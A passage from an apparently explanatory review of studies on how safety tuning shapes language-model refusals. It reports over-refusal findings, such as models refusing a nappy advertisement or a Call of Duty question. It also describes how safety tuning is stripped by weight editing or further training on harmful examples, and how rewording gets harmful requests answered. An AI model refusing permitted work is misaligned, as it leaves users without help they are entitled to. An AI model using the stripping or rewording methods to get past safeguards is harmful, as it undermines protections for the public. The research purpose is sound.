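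Maini and colleagues repeated this last test with different pretraining data to find out which changes to the data mattered. All the models below had safety tuning and then the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (rated 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
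| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags | about 8% |

Using only the safest text made the result worse. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material cannot learn how to respond to it. Replacing that material with cautious discussions and refusals worked much better than deleting it. The researchers credit the articles about ethics with the largest gain, but the table shows a drop of 5.1 points for the articles, compared with 8.5 for the refusal conversations and 10.2 for the rewritten text.

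The last step in the table is harder to interpret because the tags also let the system discard possible continuations that the model associates with harm as it generates text. The full drop from 38.8% to about 8% may therefore reflect this filtering as well as what the model had learned. The 20.0% figure is a better measure of the effect of the content changes alone.

A follow-up study by several of the same researchers found a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the five-point increase from using only safe text was due to chance. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining and used the safety data for the rest. Among the base models, the one trained entirely on safe text was the least safe when it generated text in the ordinary way.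 The safest received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

These results make it unlikely that filtering alone causes base models to refuse, and much more plausible that synthetic data could. They don't show that the developers of Gemma or Qwen deliberately put refusals into their pretraining data. A low ASR on unfinished texts also doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses, since it may continue the text harmlessly.

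Not all ordinary base models have an ASR near 44%. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of only 9.9% on the same unfinished texts for a model trained on educational web pages, slightly lower than the 11% for Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model. Li and colleagues used about a sixth as much pretraining text as Maini and colleagues, so their model may have been less able to write a coherent harmful continuation. When they added short safety judgements throughout the pretraining text, the rate fell to 2.9%, which is further evidence that pretraining data affects a base model's behaviour.

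Li and colleagues also found that the released safety-pretrained model refused too many harmless requests, including one for a nappy advertisement and one for a Japan travel itinerary in Shakespearean style. It scored 13.1% on a test of following instructions, against 27.4% for their ordinary model. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in over-refusal on a different set of harmless requests, so it is uncertain how much safety pretraining increases over-refusal, but part of the low ASR may come from a general reluctance to help.

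Users of an open-weight model can also try to remove its refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) found that models pretrained with several safety measures kept refusing more reliably after such attempts than models pretrained with only one.

### Base models as controls

A base model is still a good control for measuring what all the training after pretraining changed, but it is a worse guide to how a model would behave if it had never learned to refuse. Suppose a model that never learned to refuse would give harmful answers to 80% of requests, while the base model does so for 40% and the tuned model for 2%. The gap between the base and tuned models is 38 points, but the total effect of learning to refuse is 78 points.

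Base-model refusals can hide less of safety tuning's effect when the base model's harmful-answer rate is high. The Gemma-7B base model gave harmful answers to 85.4% of Qi and colleagues' requests, so refusals can have hidden at most about 15 points of the effect. A low rate is harder to interpret. To check how much of it comes from refusals, researchers can report the base model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests and try several prompt formats.

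A base model can look aligned or unaligned depending on which requests it is tested on. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the Qwen-2.5-7B base model had an ASR of 7.5% on AdvBench, 34.0% on HarmBench and 61.5% on 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, which resemble harmless ones. The Llama-3-8B base model had an ASR of 52.9% on AdvBench, so tuning that lowered both models' ASR to zero would produce a gap about seven times as large for Llama as for Qwen on AdvBench.

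When a model's pretraining data is public, as with Pythia and Olmo, researchers can search it for refusals. With most other open-weight models, outsiders cannot tell whether the base version refuses because of what people wrote on the web or because the developer added safety data to pretraining. If the developer added safety data, the model that the comparison treats as unaligned has already had some safety training. For recent models, a version tuned only to be helpful is therefore a useful second control, although it may inherit refusals from its base model.

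## How much of the gap is due to safety tuning rather than instruction tuning?

A chat model usually differs from its base version in at least four ways. It has had instruction tuning and safety tuning, it receives requests in a template that the base model never learned, and its developer may have trained it on extra data such as mathematics and code. The raw gap in harmful answers combines the effects of all four.

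### Separating the two kinds of tuning

A third model, tuned only to be helpful, lets researchers split the gap. If $H$ is a model's harmful-answer rate, then:

$$H_{\text{base}}-H_{\text{aligned}}=(H_{\text{base}}-H_{\text{helpful}})+(H_{\text{helpful}}-H_{\text{aligned}})$$

The gap between the base and aligned models is the effect of instruction tuning (the base model's rate minus the helpful-only model's) plus the effect of safety tuning (the helpful-only model's rate minus the aligned model's). The first effect can be negative, because a model that has learned to answer requests will answer harmful ones too. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 70% of requests, the helpful-only model to 90% and the aligned model to 5%. Instruction tuning raised the rate by 20 points and safety tuning lowered it by 85, so the raw gap is 65 points.

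Instruction tuning makes a large difference to whether a model can answer at all. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) gave four base models 805 ordinary requests in a chat template. Human raters found at most 6% of any base model's responses acceptable. After instruction tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the figure was between 92% and 99%. Base models do better in formats that suit them, but a model that can't answer ordinary requests in a given format will rarely give useful answers to harmful ones in that format.

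A system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the user's message, can affect compliance with unsafe requests as much as training does. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on 200 unsafe requests with and without one. Without a system prompt, the model fully complied with 64% of the requests. With one that emphasised safety, it complied with 3.5%. The weights were the same both times, so a researcher who gives such a prompt only to the chat version of a model could mistake the prompt's effect for the effect of safety tuning.

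### Adding safety examples to the same model

Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, avoids most of these problems because its LLaMA 7B models differ only in the number of safety examples they were trained on. To make those examples, the researchers took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal.

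The model trained without safety examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. They also scored the models' responses with a classifier trained to rate harmfulness from 0 to 4. The average score began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Five hundred examples are about 2.4% of the training data.

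With 500 examples, the average score on malicious instructions was 1.22. This score can't be converted into an ASR, especially since the classifier often misclassified helpful answers to harmless requests as harmful. The safety-tuned models also did better on OpenAI's moderation tool and in a blind comparison by two of the researchers, so the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

Adding 2,000 safety examples to the training data did not measurably reduce general ability. Accuracy went from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ, a reading test, and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The share of responses that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model went from 30.2% to 33.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

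Bianchi and colleagues reported scores rather than refusal rates, so the refusal rates here come from An and colleagues. They tuned four base models separately on 1,000 examples from each of three ordinary datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA), and added up to 500 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. A language model then classified each response as compliance or refusal, and was correct on 98% of 120 test cases. The table shows averages over all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

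| Safety examples added | AdvBench requests refused | HarmBench requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 23% | 7% |
| 100 | 93% | 62% | 16% |
| 200 | 96% | 69% | 18% |
| 500 | 97% | 72% | 19% |

The first 100 safety-tuning examples raised refusals by 69 points on AdvBench and 39 on HarmBench, and the next 400 added much less. A developer can therefore get a good score on AdvBench with very little safety tuning. HarmBench is harder, and the model still failed to refuse more than a quarter of its requests after 500 examples.

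These results also help explain why Mistral's chat models refuse so little. An and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B v0.3 on ordinary data and 100 safety examples, and it refused between 89% and 99% of AdvBench requests, depending on the ordinary data. The base model can therefore learn to refuse, and the low refusal rate of Mistral's own chat models seems to be the company's choice. After Röttger and colleagues reported the unsafe behaviour of an earlier version, Mistral added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated.

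The experiments show that a small amount of safety tuning is enough to produce a large gap. We can't tell from them how much of the gap in Meta's or Google's models comes from safety tuning rather than instruction tuning, because nobody outside those companies has the helpful-only versions. The helpful-only models in these experiments also refused about a quarter of AdvBench prompts, perhaps because of their pretraining data, which left less room for the safety examples to increase refusals.

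### Learning to refuse without seeing a harmful request

In a second experiment, An and colleagues trained base models on responses without the requests, so the models could not learn from this training which requests to refuse. The responses included 100 to 500 refusals that named the reason for refusing, such as that the activity was illegal.

Many of the models trained without the requests still refused harmful requests. The table compares them with models trained on the same material with the requests included. Each figure is the average refusal rate over AdvBench, HarmBench and two other sets of unsafe requests, for models with 500 refusals in their training data.

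| Base model | Alpaca: responses only / with requests | Dolly: responses only / with requests | LIMA: responses only / with requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88% / 92% | 65% / 93% | 72% / 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% / 91% | 71% / 92% | 85% / 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% / 90% | 76% / 86% | 35% / 69% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 49% / 89% | 39% / 87% | 41% / 69% |

An and colleagues describe the response-only models' refusal rates as approaching those of ordinary tuning. That is fair for Gemma 2 9B trained on Alpaca and LIMA, and for Llama trained on LIMA, where training on responses alone did better. But Mistral trained only on the responses in Alpaca or Dolly refused about half as often as it did after ordinary tuning.

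The successful cases are hard to explain unless the base model could already connect a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, with a refusal that mentions illegality. The Alpaca version of Gemma 2 9B refused 97% of AdvBench requests but only 32% of harmless XSTest requests, so it was not simply refusing everything. Similarly, Bianchi and colleagues' model without safety examples gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but argued for the same claim when told to. Much of what safety tuning adds seems to be getting the model to act regularly on distinctions it already learned in pretraining.

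An and colleagues also tried this without training, by showing two base models a few example responses in the prompt. The models' safety ratings were about as good as when the prompt also contained the matching requests. This is weaker evidence, because both prompts told the models not to produce harmful or illegal content.

### A general disposition or a list of topics?

In June 2026, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned to refuse help with harassment will also refuse help with chemical weapons (*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*). They tuned Mistral 7B on Alpaca to make a helpful-only model, which their tables label "base" although it has had instruction tuning. They then trained twelve copies of it, each on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples.

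Four of the copies were trained on safety examples from many categories of harm, four on examples about harassment only, and four on examples about illegal activities only. Within each group, the copies differed in the ethical outlook behind the safe responses: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-based, or deferential to humans.

Del Pinal and colleagues held one category out of each narrow training set. Two AI judges looked for chemical or biological content in 700 harassment examples and removed two of them, and found no misinformation in 700 examples of illegal activity. The researchers then tested every model on 240 HarmBench requests. They collected five responses to each request and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge them.

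| Harmful-answer rate | Helpful-only model | Narrow training | Broad training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological requests, after training on harassment | 97.6% | 31.9–44.3% | 7.6–13.8% |
| Misinformation requests, after training on illegal activities | 90.7% | 13.3–28.9% | 3.0–24.1% |
| All 240 requests, after training on harassment | 92.1% | 18.5–35.8% | 4.4–15.8% |
| All 240 requests, after training on illegal activities | 92.1% | 9.5–19.4% | 4.4–15.8% |

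Narrow safety training lowered attack success rates in held-out categories, though by less than broad training did. Among models with the same ethical outlook, training on harassment achieved between 60% and 78% of broad training's reduction for chemical and biological harm, and training on illegal activities achieved between 78% and 93% of its reduction for misinformation. These results are closer to what we would expect if safety tuning taught a completely general disposition, which would make narrow training as effective as broad training, than if it taught only a list of topics, which would leave the held-out rates above 90%.

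But a model that still helps with a third or more of chemical and biological requests is not safe in that category, so developers have good reason to train on examples of the harms they worry about most.

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so these figures alone don't show whether the models refuse harmful requests specifically or are reluctant to help in general. Half of the training examples were ordinary helpful ones, and the narrowly trained models took a clear position on most of 360 statements about ethics, which is evidence against general reluctance. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would have tested this more directly. The study also used only one 7-billion-parameter model, and safe responses that gave moral reasons may generalise better than stock refusals.

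*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a compatible result for a method that protects a safety-tuned model's refusals during further training. The method uses safety examples to find which changes to the weights would damage those refusals. A single generic example of a harmful request and a refusal kept the ASR about as low as 64 varied examples did, across categories including malware, fraud and privacy violations. This suggests that in a model that has already learned to refuse, refusals in different categories depend largely on the same features of the weights.

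A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can hold across topics and still depend on how the requests are phrased. When Bianchi and colleagues wrote their safety examples as questions ("How do I...?"), the models complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models whose safety examples were written as instructions. This fits Golchin and Wetter's finding that rewording harmful requests gets many more of them answered.

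### Why ASR needs a second measurement

A low ASR can reflect good judgement about harm or a tendency to refuse anything. For example, a program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message has an ASR of 0% but is useless. Testing a model only on harmful requests does not distinguish between the two.

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to measure the second possibility. It has 250 safe requests, 25 of each of ten types, that use words also found in unsafe requests. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some have a harmless target, as in killing weeds, and others concern video games, definitions or history. XSTest also has 200 unsafe requests that make small changes to the safe ones, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process.

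Three of the researchers classified the responses as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, and each response was labeled twice. In a partial refusal, a model might say that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time. The ASR in the table is the share of unsafe requests that got full compliance. The first row shows the imaginary program.

| Model | ASR on 200 unsafe requests | Safe requests fully answered | Safe requests fully refused |
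|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, original system prompt | 0% | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, no system prompt | 0% | 70.4% | 14.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 3.5% | 81.2% | 9.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 64.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 91.6% | 6.4% |

The imaginary program has the same ASR as both versions of Llama 2 and a lower ASR than GPT-4. Responses to the safe requests distinguish it from these models. They also show that Llama 2's original system prompt made the model much less helpful without lowering its ASR on this test, which was zero with or without the prompt. Meta later stopped recommending the prompt, partly in response to an earlier version of this work.

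Röttger and colleagues attribute most over-refusal to what they call lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 requests set in a safe context, including one about killing someone in the game Call of Duty. Words like "kill" may have appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety tuning, but Meta has not published the data, so nobody outside the company can check.

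Bianchi and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their model was trained with 2,000 safety examples, hardly any of which resembled XSTest's safe requests, and it refused more than half of 50 such requests. The standard ability tests had not detected this over-refusal at all, because they contain few requests that look dangerous.

### Over-refusal in recent open-weight models

How often a safety-tuned model refuses safe requests depends on how developers train it to refuse harmful ones. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tuned three base models on 16,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 safety examples. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether a request is harmful, and preference tuning. Each cell gives the ASR on StrongREJECT requests, most of them disguised by an attack, followed by the share of safe XSTest requests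 that the model refused.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preference tuning | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

For all three models, ordinary fine-tuning had both the highest ASR and the highest over-refusal of the three methods, so a safer model does not always refuse more harmless requests. Gemma with reasoning had the best result, with ASR falling by 64 points while over-refusal hardly changed.

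That result needs some caution because Nguyen, Dras and Naseem counted refusals by keyword matching, which may miss a refusal that comes after a long explanation. In Röttger and colleagues' data, keyword matching found refusals in 7.5% of Mistral's responses to unsafe requests, while human readers found full or partial refusals in 36%. The preference-tuned models also had different training data, so the tuning method may not be the only reason for their low ASRs.

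Released models appear to do better than most of these experimental ones, but developers often report XSTest as a single accuracy figure that combines safe and unsafe requests. Ettinger and colleagues report figures of about 91% for Olmo 3 7B Think. If every request counts equally, a model could score 91% by refusing 16% of the safe requests and all the unsafe ones, or by answering all the safe requests and 20% of the unsafe ones. The program that refuses everything would score 44%.

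The combined figures are still useful for comparing stages of one model's training. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter model from the same institute as Olmo correctly handled 98.4% of HarmBench requests after supervised fine-tuning and 94.7% at the end of training, while its XSTest accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.3%. The later training may have made the model slightly less cautious and reduced unnecessary refusals.

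Olmo 3 7B follows the same pattern on harmful requests. On AILuminate, a second list that Latif and colleagues used, unsafe answers fell from 35.4% for the base model to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.8% for the finished Instruct model. By this measure alone, the later stages appear to have made the model worse.

XSTest is becoming too easy to reveal much over-refusal in the strongest models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe requests, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. An open-weight model that refuses few of XSTest's safe requests may also refuse many other harmless requests.

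Some open-weight models rarely refuse prompts on specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) collected 180 responses per model to benign and borderline prompts about biological research. DeepSeek R1 never refused and Mistral Large 3 refused once, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused 97.2% of the time overall and 91.7% of the time on benign prompts. Reframing the same prompts raised Mistral's refusal rate from 0.6% to as much as 35.6% and DeepSeek's from 0% to as much as 31.1%.

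## What happens to the rates when safety tuning is removed?

A stripped model is a released model whose safety tuning someone has removed by further training or by editing the weights. Comparing the two isolates the effect of refusals better than comparing the released model with its base model, because the stripped model still answers like an assistant, uses the same chat template and has the same knowledge from pretraining. If it gives more harmful answers, the main reason should be that it is more willing to help.

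Stripping a model's safety tuning can damage its abilities, so researchers need to measure willingness and capability separately. It can also suppress refusals the model learned in pretraining, so the gap between a released model and its stripped version may not be due to safety tuning alone.

### Multiplying willingness by capability

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap in two families of chat models, Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). To test willingness to comply, they asked the models 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model had written the questions, and a safety classifier had removed any it labeled safe. They then used StrongREJECT's judge to determine whether each response complied.

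Dombrowski and colleagues tested capability with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but a model that does well on them probably has related dangerous knowledge. As the model's answer, they took the one of the four options to which it assigned the highest probability, so even a model inclined to refuse gave an answer.

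They call the product of the two results "effective dangerous capability":

$$E=\text{accuracy on WMDP}\times\text{compliance rate}$$

The safety gap is $E$ for the stripped model minus $E$ for the released one. For example, the released Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% of the biology questions correctly but complied with about 0% of the requests about biological weapons, so its $E$ was 0.73 × 0.00 = 0. After editing, its accuracy was 74% and its compliance rate was 98%, so its $E$ was 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73. The safety gap is therefore 0.73, nearly all of it from the increase in compliance.

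The table shows the biology results for Llama. "Trained" means the safety tuning was removed by further training on harmful examples, and "edited" means it was removed by editing the weights.

| Llama model | Accuracy, released | Compliance: released / trained / edited | $E$: released / trained / edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% / 58% / 67% | 0.01 / 0.33 / 0.38 |
| 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% / 70% / 85% | 0.02 / 0.47 / 0.56 |
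| 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% / 73% / 98% | 0.00 / 0.53 / 0.73 |
| 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% / 78% / 99% | 0.15 / 0.64 / 0.81 |
| 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% / 80% / not tested | 0.03 / 0.68 / not tested |

Removing the safety tuning changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point in any of these models. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that Meta's safety tuning mostly made the models less willing to share dangerous knowledge and did little to remove that knowledge. They say compliance was typically below 5% before removal and up to 95% afterwards, although some of their edited models reached 99% or 100%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and all the Qwen models are exceptions to the first figure. As released, the Qwen models complied with between 20% and 75% of the biology requests.

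### Why the gap grows with model size

The safety gap generally widened with model size. In Llama models whose safety tuning was removed by further training, it grew from 0.32 at 1 billion parameters to 0.65 at 405 billion. However, it dipped from 0.53 at 8 billion to 0.49 at 70 billion, where the released model already complied more often.

Larger models' greater knowledge explains only part of the growth. Between the edited 1B and 8B models, accuracy rose by about a third, from 56% to 74%, while compliance rose by almost half, from 67% to 98%. Some of the rise in compliance may be a rise in capability, in which case the product of accuracy and compliance counts capability twice. StrongREJECT's judge gives low scores to vague answers, so a small model that tries to help but writes something useless may count as not complying.

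In Qwen2.5, by contrast, the gap grew mainly because the larger released model refused far more. The gap rose from 0.10 for the edited 1.5B model to 0.65 for the edited 72B one. Over that range, $E$ rose from 0.60 to 0.82 for the edited models but fell from 0.50 to 0.18 for the released ones. A wide safety gap can therefore partly reflect good default behaviour.

The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a negative gap. It complied with 74% of the biology requests as released, so there were few refusals for further training to remove. That training, on harmful examples, lowered both its accuracy and its compliance, and $E$ fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

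### What the product leaves out

$E$ is only a rough estimate of how much harmful help a model would give. A model that guessed every answer would get about 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, so if it also complied with every request, its $E$ would be about 0.25. Choosing the right option from four is also easier than writing instructions that work.

Multiplying two averages assumes that willingness and knowledge are unrelated. Suppose a model would comply with 50% of harmful requests and knows enough to answer 50% of all harmful requests. The product is 25%, but the true share answered correctly could be anywhere from 0%, if the model complies only when it doesn't know the answer, to 50%, if it complies only when it does. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that $E$ may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They would have preferred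 to use realistic dangerous requests with expert-written answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

WMDP accuracy also did not reflect some of the damage done by stripping. The researchers asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 93% as released, 92% after editing and 70% after further training on harmful examples, although its WMDP biology accuracy was 73% or 74% in all three versions. Further training typically lowered the Llama models' trivia scores by 10 to 30 points, with smaller drops in larger models.

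### The same refusal rate can hide different abilities

Halloran studied these side effects in more detail in April 2026. He removed safety tuning from six models by further training and by editing, then tested how often they refused StrongREJECT requests and how well they did other tasks. The results for Llama 3.1 8B depended heavily on the method.

| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | Released | Further training | Editing |
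|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT requests refused | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Error rate on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.8% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Summaries of meetings with factual errors | 54.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3% | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| Score on IFEval (following instructions) | 79.9% | 30.9% | 80.3% |

Both methods removed most of the refusals, but only the edited model kept its other abilities. The further-trained model made factual errors in nearly all its summaries and did far worse at following instructions. For that model, it is wrong to assume that removing safety tuning mainly changes willingness to comply. Dombrowski and colleagues used different training and found no loss of accuracy on WMDP, so the damage also depends on how the model is trained.

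Halloran also tested whether the models would help with 1,000 cyberattack requests from CyberSecEval 3, a benchmark from Meta. In that test, a response counts as a success if a judge decides it would help the attack. Each cell below gives the success rate for the released model, then after further training, then after editing.

| Model | StrongREJECT requests refused | Cyberattack requests helped |
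|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% / 24.6% / 38.7% | 67.7% / 97.8% / 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% / 24.9% / 9.9% | 98.1% / 97.7% / 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% / 50.8% / 22.4% | 93.0% / 93.6% / 96.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2% / 34.8% / 70.6% | 80.5% / 60.1% / 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4% / 21.7% / 26.2% | 92.7% / 88.1% / 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3% / 28.8% / 26.5% | 59.0% / 82.3% / 82.4% |

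A lower refusal rate did not reliably mean more harmful help. After further training, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B refused less than half as often as before but helped with fewer cyberattacks. The edited version still refused 70.6% of the StrongREJECT requests, more than the trained version did, but it helped with many more attacks.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a lower refusal rate isn't always necessary for harmful capability, although Halloran describes it as necessary but not sufficient. As released, the model refused 98.4% of StrongREJECT requests but helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests. Removing its safety tuning eliminated most of its refusals on StrongREJECT and changed its rate on the cyberattack requests by less than one percentage point.

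The row for Qwen2.5 14B needs particular caution because the original may be a base model. Halloran groups it with the instruction-tuned models, but the paper gives the original's name as "Qwen2.5-14B", without the "Instruct" that Alibaba adds to its chat versions. If the name is right, Halloran stripped a base model, and its refusal rate of 80.5% is another example of a base model that refuses most harmful requests. Its IFEval score of 54.6% fits this explanation, since the other two models in that group scored 79.9% and 86.8%. However, the paper may have just left out part of the name.

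### The supply of stripped models

Other people publish models with the safety tuning already removed, often labelled "uncensored", so users don't have to remove it themselves. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and found 8,608 repositories (pages from which users can download a model's files) that appeared to contain such models. Some of the search terms, such as "roleplay", don't necessarily mean that anyone removed the model's safety tuning.

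The September 2025 preprint reported that the stripped models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. The journal version, published a month later, revised the figures to 80.0% and 19.2%. These rates come from 50 requests put to 20 stripped models and five unmodified ones, so they don't describe all 8,608 repositories. The five unmodified models were also not matched one to one with the stripped ones, so the comparison is looser than those by Halloran and by Dombrowski and colleagues.

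Not every compliant answer in this test was seriously harmful. Sokhansanj counted partial compliance, and some requests concerned matters that Chinese law regulates, such as social stability. Even unmodified models often answered those requests. On requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, compliance rose from almost zero in unmodified models to more than 75% in modified ones.

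In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) later counted 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 redistributions on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Redistributions are compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers, and there were about 2.4 for each original. The totals are approximate because the company counted repositories, not unique models, and used a language model to classify them without checking a sample by hand.

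Stripped models are hard to withdraw because the people who redistribute them are mostly not the people who stripped them. If Hugging Face removes an original, copies often remain under other accounts. Three accounts are responsible for 52% of the copies. After an automated tool appeared in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Other counts differ widely because they use different definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 17,104 "uncensorship-related" models, using search terms that included words for sexual content. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported more than 6,000 models stripped of safety tuning by one kind of editing, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped in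 July 2026, many of which were still there in November. Thousands of models are available by any of these counts, but the counts can't be compared across dates to measure growth.

### Testing for misuse and for ordinary use

These results support the view that developers should test an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The released 405-billion-parameter Llama looks hardly more dangerous than the 1-billion-parameter one, with an $E$ of 0.03 against 0.01. After further training on harmful examples, their $E$ values rise to 0.68 and 0.33. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that tests with the safeguards intact mislead anyone estimating the risk of deliberate misuse. In developers' publications, they found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models with the safeguards removed, and no safety evaluations at all from DeepSeek.

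A high score for a model stripped of safety tuning doesn't by itself show that releasing it would increase harm, because equally capable models may already be available. OpenAI took this into account in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which assesses its open-weight model gpt-oss. Because a developer can do little once the weights are public, the company put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much the model would add to existing capabilities. For comparison, it used a helpful-only version of its closed model o3 to estimate the most an attacker could get from a closed model.

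Default behaviour still matters, because most people probably don't look for a stripped model. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the collection of stripped models, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since one person can download a model many times and the count excludes people who use a model through a hosted service. Hosted services rarely offer stripped models, though, so counting hosted users would probably reduce the stripped models' share.

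Halloran adds that safety tuning is a barrier to people who lack the skill to get around it. The public availability of stripped models weakens this argument, because downloading one takes much less skill than making one. The barrier is probably more useful against casual misuse than against determined attackers. Released models can also lose refusals by accident, for instance when a company trains one on harmless data, so a low default attack success rate doesn't guarantee that products built on the model will refuse as reliably.

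The default protection also varies widely between models. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave ten models 1,290 tasks involving software flaws. Five of the seven closed models refused every task that asked them to demonstrate or exploit a flaw. Of the three open-weight models, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five and GLM 5.3 none. Removing safety tuning from these open-weight models would barely change their refusal rates on such tasks, because they rarely refuse as released.

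## How deeply does safety tuning change a model?

Further training or editing can remove most of a model's refusals while leaving its knowledge largely intact. Qi and colleagues argue that safety tuning mainly changes the first few words of a response. After those words, the chat model's predictions stay close to the base model's. They call this "shallow safety alignment".

### Starting a base model's answer with a refusal

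Chat models tend to begin their refusals with the same few phrases. On the 330 HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with phrases like these and let the models continue. GPT-4 rated the harm in each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

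| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no supplied opening, the chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. A five-word opening therefore brought Gemma's base model down to the level of its chat model, and Llama's close to it. Text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to help, and the base models had learned this in pretraining. The shorter openings worked less well, probably because "I apologize" can also introduce an answer, as in an apology for a late reply.

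This experiment shows that a developer could make a base model look safe on this test just by making a few opening words more likely. It does not show that Meta's or Google's training worked this way, so Qi and colleagues also compared the models' predictions directly.

### Comparing predictions word by word

At each point in a response, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' probabilities differ at that point. If $P(w)$ is the aligned model's probability for token $w$ and $Q(w)$ is the base model's, then:

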